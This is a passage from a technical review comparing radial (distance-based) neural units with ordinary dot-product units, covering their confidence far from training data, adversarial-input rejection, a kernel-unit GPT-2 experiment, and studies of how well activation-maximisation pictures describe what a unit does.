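Sapkota examined the centres of that version after training on Fashion-MNIST. The networks had 100 or 500 hidden units and trained for 30 epochs, with a low or a high learning rate for the centres. Centres that started as training images still looked like clothing, though the high learning rate added artefacts. Centres that started as random noise came to resemble the inputs. With the low learning rate, Sapkota reports this resemblance for the average of a class's centres.

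This resemblance is expected from the gradient. The distance between an input x and a centre c changes fastest when c moves directly towards or away from x, so each training step adds or subtracts a multiple of x − c. Repeated steps towards inputs make the centre a weighted average of pictures, while steps away can leave patterns that appear in no picture.

The class averages are weaker evidence than the individual centres. With 500 units there are about 50 centres per class, and averaging 50 centres shrinks independent noise by a factor of about seven. An average can therefore look like a shirt even when each of its centres looks mostly like noise. The individual centres matter for activation maximisation because each one is its unit's preferred input.

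### Confidence far from the data

A stronger argument for radial units is how they handle inputs unlike the training data. As described earlier, a ReLU classifier becomes almost certain of some class far along nearly every ray. Hein and colleagues prove that a radial classifier instead becomes uncertain far from the training data. They say this was already known qualitatively, but they could not find a precise statement of it.

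Their Theorem 3.2 covers a classifier with one Gaussian unit centred on each training point x_l. The score of class k is

f_k(x) = Σ_l α_kl · exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²),

where γ sets the width of the bumps and α_kl is the weight of training point l for class k. Let r be the distance from the input to the nearest training point and K the number of classes. Let α be the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes, Σ_l |α_kl − α_jl|. If

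r² ≥ (1/γ) · log(α / log(1 + Kε)),

then the softmax probability of every class lies within ε of 1/K.

The result holds because every bump is at most exp(−γr²) at the input, so no two class scores can differ by more than α·exp(−γr²). The condition on r makes this difference at most log(1 + Kε). The softmax then gives each class a probability of at most (1 + Kε)/K = 1/K + ε and at least 1/(K(1 + Kε)) ≥ 1/K − ε.

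With K = 10, γ = 1, α = 10 and ε = 0.01, every class has a probability between 9% and 11% at any input further than √(log(10/log(1.1))) ≈ 2.2 from all the training points. The weights have little effect on this distance, since raising α from 10 to 1,000 only increases it to about 3.0.

The width is hard to choose for pictures. A 28-by-28 picture that differs from its nearest training picture by 0.1 at every pixel is at a distance of 2.8 from it. With γ = 1, the classifier would give it about 10% for every class, however clear the picture was. With γ = 1/131, typical random pictures still produce a response, but the guarantee starts at a distance of 24.7, and no two pictures with pixels between 0 and 1 are more than 28 apart. A classifier wide enough to recognise new pictures therefore has almost no guarantee inside the pixel range.

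The theorem also covers only units that compare the input itself with stored points. In a deep network, the top layer compares hidden vectors with stored centres, and the layers below may map a very strange image close to one of them. Hein and colleagues call proving a similar result for a class of neural networks a very important open problem. Rashid and colleagues later gave one answer, which adds an extra class to ordinary networks and needs no radial units.

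A bounded response does not guarantee low confidence. Far from the origin, the output of Bouhsine's proposed unit, which mixes alignment with distance, approaches a value that depends on the input's direction. Suppose two classes have the perpendicular weights (3, 1) and (−1, 3). Far out in the direction (3, 1), their scores approach 10 and 0, and a softmax gives the first class a probability of 0.99995. The confidence has an upper limit below 1, as Bouhsine claims, but that limit can be very close to 1.

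### Rejecting unfamiliar and adversarial inputs

Sapkota tested how well the ε unit rejects inputs that are unlike every centre. On Fashion-MNIST it easily rejected random inputs.

Adversarial examples were harder to reject. Sapkota generated them with eight attack methods that had full access to the network, and enlarged the changes to the pictures because some attacks were too weak to succeed. Sapkota tried a range of values for the threshold ε to minimise the share of genuine pictures that the network rejected plus the share of adversarial ones that fooled it without being rejected. In one network, a threshold of 2.0 rejected genuine pictures as well as adversarial ones, 15.12 was about right and 45.68 was too high.

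At a well-chosen threshold the network rejected many adversarial examples, and networks whose centres looked most like real pictures did best. The results were weaker when Sapkota limited the altered pixels to the range of the data, −1 to 1, than when they could go from −10 to 10. If the centres lie between −1 and 1, a picture can be at most 56 from a centre in the narrow range but up to 308 in the wide one, and an adversarial example far from every centre is easy to detect.

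Real image files have a limited pixel range, so the weaker result is the relevant one. It probably still overstates how well the method works, because Sapkota chose the threshold ε by looking at the attacks it was meant to stop. An attacker who knew ε could also aim to stay below it.

Rejecting pictures by their distance from the nearest centre works poorly against small changes. The ProtoPNet attack described earlier changed each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels out of 256, or about 0.06 on the scale from −1 to 1. Over 784 pixels, such a change has a length of at most about 1.8, so by the triangle inequality it moves the picture at most 1.8 further from any centre. With a threshold of 15.12, a picture that starts within 13 of its nearest centre will always pass. The rule can catch large alterations, but it catches invisible ones only in pictures that were already close to the threshold.

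Another approach adds distances after training, by fitting a Gaussian distribution to the hidden vectors of an ordinary network and treating inputs whose vectors lie far from it as unfamiliar. Rashid and colleagues agree that this prevents high confidence far from the data, but object that it needs a separate threshold for each dataset. They also report that such methods are not competitive with the best alternatives on realistic unfamiliar pictures.

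### A kernel unit in a language model

The largest experiment comes from a single-author preprint by Bouhsine of Azetta AI, dated March 2026. His networks contain units that divide the squared dot product of the input and the weights by the squared distance between them. Each unit's activation has a single peak, at an input close to its weights.

On MNIST, ten distance-based units, one per digit, reached 92.38% test accuracy after five epochs, compared with 92.08% for ten ordinary linear units. The difference is 30 of the 10,000 test pictures, about what chance alone could produce. In another comparison in the same paper, the scores are 92.18% and 92.04%. In pictures of the trained weights, the pen strokes look more localised for the distance-based units.

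That other comparison tested the effect of changing the sign of all the weights. The linear classifier's accuracy fell to 0.01%, since the right answer now got the lowest score. The new classifier's accuracy fell only to 87.87%. Bouhsine presents this as robustness, but it also suggests that distance has little effect on the classifier's answers. Changing the sign of w leaves the squared dot product unchanged but moves the centre to the opposite side of the origin, so accuracy should have collapsed if closeness to the centre decided the answers.

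His demonstration on the XOR problem supports the same conclusion. The task is to answer yes for (0, 1) and (1, 0) and no for (0, 0) and (1, 1), which no single linear unit can do. One of his units with weights (1, −1) can, because its output is zero when the two inputs are equal and positive otherwise, whatever the distance in the denominator.

On Eurlex-4K, a collection of legal documents with thousands of possible labels, the new classifier's top-ranked label was correct for 64.65% of documents, compared with 62.35% for the ordinary classifier. But the ordinary classifier scored higher on the measures that give more weight to rare labels.

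Bouhsine trained a version of the language model GPT-2 with about 124 million parameters on 2.5 billion tokens of web text. His units replaced the activation functions and the similarity measure in the attention layers, and he left out layer normalisation. The validation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not trained on, was 4.5747, compared with 4.6417 for an ordinary GPT-2. These losses are equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among about 97 and 104 equally likely tokens, respectively.

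That is a small improvement, and the learning rate may account for it. The paper says in one place that the two models used identical settings, but its detailed list gives a learning rate of 0.0003 for the new model and 0.0001 for GPT-2. A fair comparison would tune the rate for each model. The gap between training and validation loss was about 0.44 for GPT-2 and 0.53 for the new model, several times the size of the improvement.

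Bouhsine reports that the new units reduce memory use by 15% to 25% at a similar speed. However, the design was sensitive, and when he put layer normalisation back, the loss rose above 10 and training failed. The model is also tiny by current standards, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiments independently. The experiments show that a language model built from such units can learn, but not whether it would keep up with an ordinary one at a larger scale.

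### Why deep radial networks are rare

Plain Gaussian units are almost flat far from their centres, which makes them hard to train as well as hard to visualise. *Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks* (2018) tested a related kind of radial unit on MNIST, with each picture flattened into 784 numbers. Ordinary gradient descent reached at most about 85% accuracy, several points lower than the linear classifiers described earlier.

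The paper fixes this by replacing the slope in the backward pass with one that approaches zero more slowly, which it calls a pseudoderivative. The networks then train easily to high accuracy. Linse's group later also used a different slope in the backward pass to visualise ReLU networks.

Kurbiel and Khaleghian (2017), in *Training of Deep Neural Networks based on Distance Measures using RMSProp*, changed the training rule to RMSProp, which divides each weight's step by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. A weight whose gradients are around 10⁻⁶ then moves about as far per step as one whose gradients are around 1. Networks with several layers of Gaussian units learned efficiently with this rule. When they also had suitable starting values, they suffered much less from vanishing and exploding gradients than traditional networks did. RMSProp cannot help if a gradient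 has been rounded to exactly zero, which may be why the starting values matter.

Bouhsine's unit is designed to avoid the flatness of the Gaussian unit in the previous section. It divides the squared dot product of the input and the weights by the squared distance between them. If the input and the weights are independent random lists of d numbers with mean zero and variance σ², the squared dot product averages dσ⁴ and the squared distance averages 2dσ², so their ratio is about σ²/2 for any d. For 784 numbers with a variance of 1/12, the ratio is about 0.04, compared with 10⁻⁵⁷ for the Gaussian unit.

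*DeepLABNet* (2019) also reports that traditional radial networks can be unstable during learning and need too many parameters for deep use. Broomhead and Lowe's method, which fixes the centres and solves a linear problem for the output weights, works for one layer. Such layers are extremely difficult to stack, because the inputs to the second layer change whenever the first layer learns. *DeepLABNet* therefore trains all the parts together by back-propagation.

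Many designers have kept ordinary layers and used radial units only at the top. *Deep-RBF Networks for Anomaly Detection in Automotive Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) uses a radial output layer that stores a vector for each class and predicts the class whose vector is nearest the hidden vector. Each unit outputs the squared distance itself, without a Gaussian, so these units, too, are lowest at their centres. The training loss pulls each hidden vector towards the right class's stored vector and pushes it away from the others, and the paper reports that this loss avoids vanishing gradients.

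*Radial Basis Function Networks for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) argues that radial networks had not become part of modern deep learning. It uses one as the classifier on top of a convolutional network, with a new activation function to make training possible. *Radial Basis Function Networks as Projection Heads in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) uses them only in the projection and prediction heads, which are small networks attached to the main one while it learns from unlabelled data. The aim is for the heads' learned parameters to show how good the main network's representations are. The main network's units are not radial, so they gain no preferred inputs.

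## How well a best input describes a unit

Most units in use are still dot-product units inside deep networks, and researchers describe them by the inputs that a restricted search finds. Even if the search finds the best input within its limits, how much we can infer from that input about the unit's response to ordinary inputs depends on what else we know about the unit.

### What the peak leaves open

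A radial unit with centre c and width s responds to an input x with exp(−‖x − c‖²/s). Its best input is c, so measuring its response to one other input is enough to find s. If the best input is (3, 1) and the response to (2, 1) is 0.78, then s is about 4. We can then predict the response to any input, such as 0.37 for (5, 1).

Recovering all of a dot-product unit's parameters takes two searches. For example, a unit might have weights (3, 1), bias −1 and a ReLU. Among inputs with an L2 norm of at most 1, the best is (0.95, 0.32), with an activation of 2.16. With a limit of 2, the highest activation is 5.32. The difference, 3.16, is the length of the weight vector, so the weights are 3.16 × (0.95, 0.32) = (3, 1), and the bias is 2.16 − 3.16 = −1.

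For a deep unit, no small number of extra measurements is enough. Consider two units with one input x between 0 and 1:

A(x) = 0.02x + 1.96·max(0, x − 0.5)
B(x) = 1.98x − 1.96·max(0, x − 0.5)

Units A and B both give 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1 and increase in between, so they have the same best and worst inputs and the same activations there. At x = 0.5, however, A gives 0.01 and B gives 0.99.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, prove a general version of this. They consider functions whose inputs and activations lie between 0 and 1. They give the viewer the best input, the worst input and the activations at both, which is more than the usual picture, and let the viewer use any rule to predict the activation for a new input. Guessing halfway between the lowest and highest activations is never wrong by more than half the range. Their first theorem shows that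 no rule can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks, because for every network there is another with the same best and worst inputs and the same two activations, on which the rule is wrong for some input by at least half the range. Their second theorem shows that the viewer cannot even be sure whether the new activation is closer to the highest or the lowest.

The table gives their answers for several kinds of prior knowledge.

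| What the viewer already knows about the function | Can the viewer reliably predict the activation? | Can the viewer tell whether it is nearer the highest or the lowest? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | no | no |
| It is a neural network, even one trained to minimise its average error | no | no |
| It is piecewise affine, always rising or falling, or convex | no | no |
| Its steepest possible slope | no | only if that slope is small |
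| It is affine, with several inputs | no | no |
| It is affine, with one input | yes | yes |
| It is constant | yes | yes |

The row for affine functions with several inputs looks surprising after the calculation with two searches, but the pixel box explains it. As an earlier section showed, the units with weights (3, 1) and (1, 3) share a best input in this box. They also share a worst input, (0, 0), and the two units have equal activations at each of these inputs. At the input (1, 0), however, the first unit's activation is 3 and the second's is 1. Geirhos and colleagues remark that a regulariser could make affine functions predictable, as the norm limit did above.

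Having exactly one best input does not make a unit's response to other inputs predictable. The functions in their proof are flat over part of the range, so many inputs tie for the maximum, whereas A and B each have a single best input. Any prediction for x = 0.5 is still wrong by at least 0.49 for A or B.

Knowing that the unit is radial helps the viewer work out the rest of its behaviour from its best and worst inputs. Suppose that the centre is (0.8, 0.6) and both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The worst input is then the furthest corner, (0, 0), at a distance of 1 from the centre. If the activation there is 0.018, the width is 0.25, and the viewer knows everything about the unit. This fails if the centre lies outside the allowed range. Radial units with centres (2, 3) and (3, 2) and the same width have the same best allowed input, (1, 1), the same worst one, (0, 0), and the same activations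 at both, yet they respond differently to (1, 0). It also fails in a deeper layer, because a radial unit on top of other layers need not be radial as a function of the pixels.

These theorems show that the picture alone cannot rule out a unit like A when the truth is B, but they don't show how often training produces such pairs. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that reliable visualisation needs either a different method or networks with more built-in structure, and they suggest units that behave more linearly. Distance-based units would be another such structure, provided the layers below them don't undo the benefit.

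### Several kinds of preferred input

In *Feature Visualization*, unit 55 in a middle layer of GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) responds to cats' faces, foxes' faces and the bodies of cars. Each search produces only one picture, so Olah's group ran several searches together and added a term that rewards differences between the pictures.

The search measures how similar the pictures are with a technique from programs that copy artistic styles. For each picture it computes a table G, in which the entry G_ij is the product of the activations of channels i and j, summed over all positions. The table records which channels are active together, but not where. If only the first of two channels is active in one picture, and only the second in another, the two tables have a cosine similarity of 0. Identical pictures have a similarity of 1. The search maximises the unit's activation minus the sum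 of these similarities over all pairs of pictures.

Generating several pictures for a unit and pushing them to differ revealed variety that a single picture had hidden. One unit responded to four different curved patterns, and another to several types of ball. However, the pressure to differ can add unrelated details, such as eyes. The method also does not separate the results as a person would, with footballs in one picture and golf balls in another. Nor does it show whether the pictures cover every kind of input the unit prefers, so a unit with four kinds in its pictures may have only those four or may have ten.

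A unit can have a unique best input and still respond strongly to very different inputs. The response exp(−x²) + 0.9·exp(−(x − 10)²) is highest close to x = 0 but reaches 0.9 again at x = 10, and a picture of the best input doesn't show this second peak. A radial unit has only one peak over its own inputs, but in a deeper layer it can have a second over the network's inputs. If the layer below computes |x| and the centre is 3, the unit responds fully to both x = 3 and x = −3. Photographs of cats and cars could likewise produce hidden vectors near the same centre.

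### Inputs that activate a unit less strongly

Even a unit with one kind of best input may respond to something else at half strength. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much of a unit's influence comes from its strongest inputs. They set the activations of ResNet-50's channels to zero, one channel at a time, and recorded how this changed the network's accuracy and loss on each image in the ImageNet validation set. For each image, they averaged the two changes and took the absolute value. They then added up these values, starting with the images that activated the channel most.

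| Images, from the highest activation down | Share of the channel's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% |

Each of the top 15 images has about nine times the effect of an average image, but 15 images are so few that together they account for almost none of the total. One well-known program that writes descriptions of units uses 15 images, and another uses 100. The strongest images matter more in later layers, with the top 10% accounting for 39% of the effect in the last group of layers, compared with 12% in the first layer. Since the measure counts harmful effects as well as helpful ones, some of the effect at low activations may come from incidental interference rather than a feature the unit detects.

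Images that activate a unit less strongly can also show different things from those that activate it most. In one of the last layers, channel 136 responds most to snow and skiing, and less strongly to dogs and similar animals. The descriptions from earlier methods mention only the snow. Channel 140 is more consistent. It responds to birds throughout, though the type of bird varies with the strength of the activation.

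Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a unit as a weighted sum of at most ten concepts, such as w₁ × dog + w₂ × pet. To predict the unit's activation on an image, they multiply each weight by the probability that the image contains the concept and add the results. For ResNet-50, the correlation between predicted and real activations on images not used for fitting was 0.38, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method. They also replaced the real activations with the predicted ones and measured how well the network still worked, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average activation. The new descriptions scored 0.07 and the best earlier ones 0.02, so a description fitted to the whole range of activations still misses most of what a unit does. They attribute this partly to their tools but largely to the units, many of which may have no simple description.

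Quite different images can also produce the same lower activation in a radial unit. The first-layer unit from an earlier section, with 784 pixels and a width of 131, gives 0.5 at a distance of 9.5 from its centre. An image can therefore differ from the centre by 0.34 at every pixel and still produce half the maximum, and two such images can look quite unlike each other. Unlike with channel 136, the centre and width determine the activation for both images, so these weaker responses can be predicted by calculation.

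### How well people predict activations

The practical test of a picture is whether it helps people predict how a unit will respond, since people don't calculate distances when they look at it. Two experiments from overlapping research groups tested this on InceptionV1, using pictures made by the method in *Feature Visualization*.

The first is the experiment by Borowski and colleagues from an earlier section, in which volunteers guessed which of two photographs strongly activates a channel. The main experiment had 10 participants and a follow-up 23. When participants answered correctly, they were more confident and on average 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthesised images. Experts did no better than lay people. Channels chosen for their clear pictures were not significantly easier to judge than random ones.

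The second experiment, in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested the claim that synthesised images isolate the cause of a response. Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a channel, each with a different square of 90 by 90 pixels covered in the average colour of the area beneath, and judged which copy still activated the channel more. Anyone who knew which detail caused the response would choose the copy that left it visible. The study had 323 crowdsourced participants, and two of the researchers also took the test. For reference, different groups saw synthesised images, photographs, a mixture of the two, photographs blurred except for the most important patch, or no images.

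| Task | No references | Synthesised images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong or weak photograph, nine top and nine bottom references, 10 people | about 50% | 82% | 92% |
| The same, 23 people | not reported here | 72% | 91% |
| The same 23 people, one top reference only | not reported here | 64% | 73% |
| Two covered copies, crowdsourced | 60% | 67% | 66–67% |

Synthesised images clearly helped in the first task, though less than photographs did. In the second task, they raised accuracy by about seven percentage points over having no reference images, but were no better than photographs. The researchers scored only one to six points higher than the crowd participants, so lack of effort does not explain the result. Without any knowledge of the channel, always choosing the copy that left the main object, or the more varied part of the picture, visible gave the right answer 63% of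 the time.

The two tasks differ in difficulty. The first compares photographs from opposite ends of the channel's range, and Borowski and colleagues designed it to get the best possible performance. The second compares two versions of one photograph, whose activations can be close, and people did better when the activations were further apart. Neither task covers the middle of the range. *Scale alone does not improve mechanistic interpretability in vision models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) does consider the middle. According to Oikarinen and Weng, it found that people often understand a unit's very highest activations but quickly struggle with a larger part of the range. In the test of MACO by Fel's group, pictures from this newer method did help volunteers, but the test covered only class outputs.

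Neither experiment included distance-based units. For a radial unit in the first layer whose centre is the photograph itself, the covered-copy task would have an exact answer. Covering a square with its average colour increases the squared distance from zero to the sum of the squared deviations from that average, so the copy with the less varied area underneath always gives the higher activation. The rule that scored 63% on InceptionV1 would be right every time. This advantage disappears deeper in a network, because two patches that look alike to a person can have hidden vectors that are far apart, as the JPEG experiment on prototype networks showed.

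### Pictures that a network handles differently from photographs

A synthesised picture could mislead people even if they interpret it correctly, because the network may process it differently from a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on the class outputs of an unaltered InceptionV1, since each output's purpose is known. For each class, they synthesised a picture, ran it through the network along with photographs of that class and of other classes, and compared the activations in every layer.

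They compared activations with Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how similarly two lists rank the same units. They rescaled the result so that 1 means as similar as two photographs of one class, and 0 means as similar as photographs of different classes. Throughout the first two thirds of the layers, the synthesised pictures scored close to 0, so a picture made for "cat" was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as to one of an aeroplane or a pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third. Other measures of correlation gave the same pattern.

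They conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. A defender could reply that a picture may correctly show what drives a class score even if the network processes it differently from a natural image. The researchers accept that low-level details may differ, but argue that the middle layers are supposed to detect parts of objects, which a good picture of a cat should contain. Their argument seems right if the picture is meant to trace the steps of a decision, but weaker if it is only meant to show which patterns raise the final score. The experiment covers only the class outputs of one network and uses one method of synthesis.

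One check on a best input is whether the layers before the unit process it as they process real pictures. Photographs pass automatically, and so do the prototypes of a network such as ProtoPNet, once it has replaced each one with a patch from a real picture. A radial unit in the first layer has no earlier layers where the processing could differ.

Someone can also alter a network to change the picture on purpose. The search begins with noise and passes through images that resemble no photograph, so the network can behave unusually on those images with little or no loss of accuracy on real ones. Geirhos and colleagues altered one network so that the pictures for its class outputs showed patterns they had chosen, such as the *Mona Lisa*, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They altered a ResNet-50 so that all 512 units of one layer gave nearly the same picture, and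 its accuracy did not change.

These networks contained extra parts that an inspector could find. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, showed that further training can have a similar effect without changing the network's structure. They trained the network both to produce a chosen picture and to keep its activations on real images the same. In one test, they tried to make the "wolf spider" output of ResNet-50 produce a picture of a Dalmatian with a tennis ball. The new picture had the dog's eyes, its spotted fur and the green of the ball, but didn't arrange them as in the target. Its similarity to the target, on an automatic measure, rose from 0.53 to 0.69, while the network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.1%. The output still ranked photographs of wolf spiders above other photographs almost perfectly. A stronger version raised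 the similarity to 0.72, but accuracy fell to 71.5%.

In networks that take very small images, the search reproduced the chosen picture almost exactly. Bareeva and colleagues suspect that such networks can store the whole picture in their input filters. Manipulation also worked better in networks with more parameters. With larger images it is imperfect, but good enough to mislead an auditor who relies on the search result alone. The researchers also propose a simple defence that recovers what the unit really responds to, and report that it is effective.

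A first-layer radial unit leaves much less room for such changes. As an earlier section showed, distances from N + 1 known points in general position determine a point with N coordinates. The unit's responses to N + 1 photographs therefore determine its centre if we know the width, and one more photograph determines the width too. Moving the centre would change at least one of these responses.

A radial unit's centre can still be slightly misleading, because it can include patterns that no photograph contains. Suppose a unit has two inputs and the second is 0 in all real data. Moving the centre from (2, 0) to (2, 1) multiplies the response to every real input by the same factor, 0.37 for a width of 1, and a larger weight in the next layer would cancel this. The picture of the centre would then change without any change in the network's behaviour on real data. The problem is worse for a dot-product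 unit, because changing its second weight would not alter its responses to real data at all. In deep networks, changes to the layers below a radial unit could also alter the picture without affecting behaviour on real data, as in any other network.

### Using a picture as a guess

The usual defence of activation maximisation is that it supplies hypotheses for researchers to test by other means. In an example from *Feature Visualization*, a single picture for one unit showed eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. When the search produced several different pictures, some had no eyes and one had upward curves, so fur texture was a better guess. Photographs that activated the unit broadly supported this, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture like a dog's coat. Correcting the first description took little work.

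Olah's group never claimed that the pictures were enough on their own. Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommend the method for exploration rather than confirmation, and always together with dataset examples. But they warn that other researchers have manipulated dataset examples too, so agreement between the pictures and the examples is not proof. A stronger test is to form a guess about what the unit represents, then predict its response to inputs that played no part in that guess.

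*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) runs such a test on sparse-autoencoder latents from two vision transformers, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. It adds two kinds of evidence to the usual top images: images that activate the latent weakly, and interventions. For an intervention, the program takes the list of numbers h that describes one patch of a picture and changes it to

h + (γ − 1)·z·w,

where z is the latent's current activation, w is its direction in the decoder, and γ is the factor by which the program multiplies the activation. With γ = 1 nothing changes. With γ = 0 the latent's contribution disappears, and with a larger γ it grows. A second network turns the altered patches back into a picture, so a viewer can see what the latent adds. In one example, the top and bottom images suggested something about pale tail feathers, but they fitted the bird's pose or its being in flight almost as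 well. Raising the latent turned the tail white and left the rest much as it was.

To score the explanations, the researchers picked 1,000 latents and, for each, five pairs of new photographs that were similar overall but activated the latent very differently. A language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, saw one set of evidence and predicted which photograph in each pair had the higher activation. The table shows its accuracy for DINOv3 latents. Random guessing would give 50%.

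| Evidence | Birds (NABirds) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written description of the top images | 62.8% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Top images | 66.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Top images and interventions | 68.2% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| Top and bottom images | 73.0% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| All three | 74.8% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

The bottom images help most, adding about six or seven points on birds and cars. Interventions add one or two more there but slightly lower the score on ImageNet, where the categories are coarser. A language model made these predictions, so people might not benefit to the same degree. But Borowski and colleagues found that people did better when they saw weakly activating images as well as strong ones, and three participants said the weakly activating ones were important to their decisions.

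Bottom images, which activate a latent only weakly, help because they show what the latent does not respond to, and a best input cannot show that. For a radial unit in the first layer, one weakly activating image and its measured activation would supply the width that the best input leaves out, and further images would add nothing. A latent in a vision transformer has no such radial formula in terms of the pixels, so each extra image can rule out another wrong guess about what activates it.

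The interventions are not exact either. When the program raised or lowered a latent that describes single patches, the measured activation moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. For latents that describe the whole image, which the program steers through several patch latents, it did so 87.0% of the time. A change in the reconstructed picture may therefore come partly from the autoencoder or the network that generates the picture, much as a strong prior can shape the result of activation maximisation.
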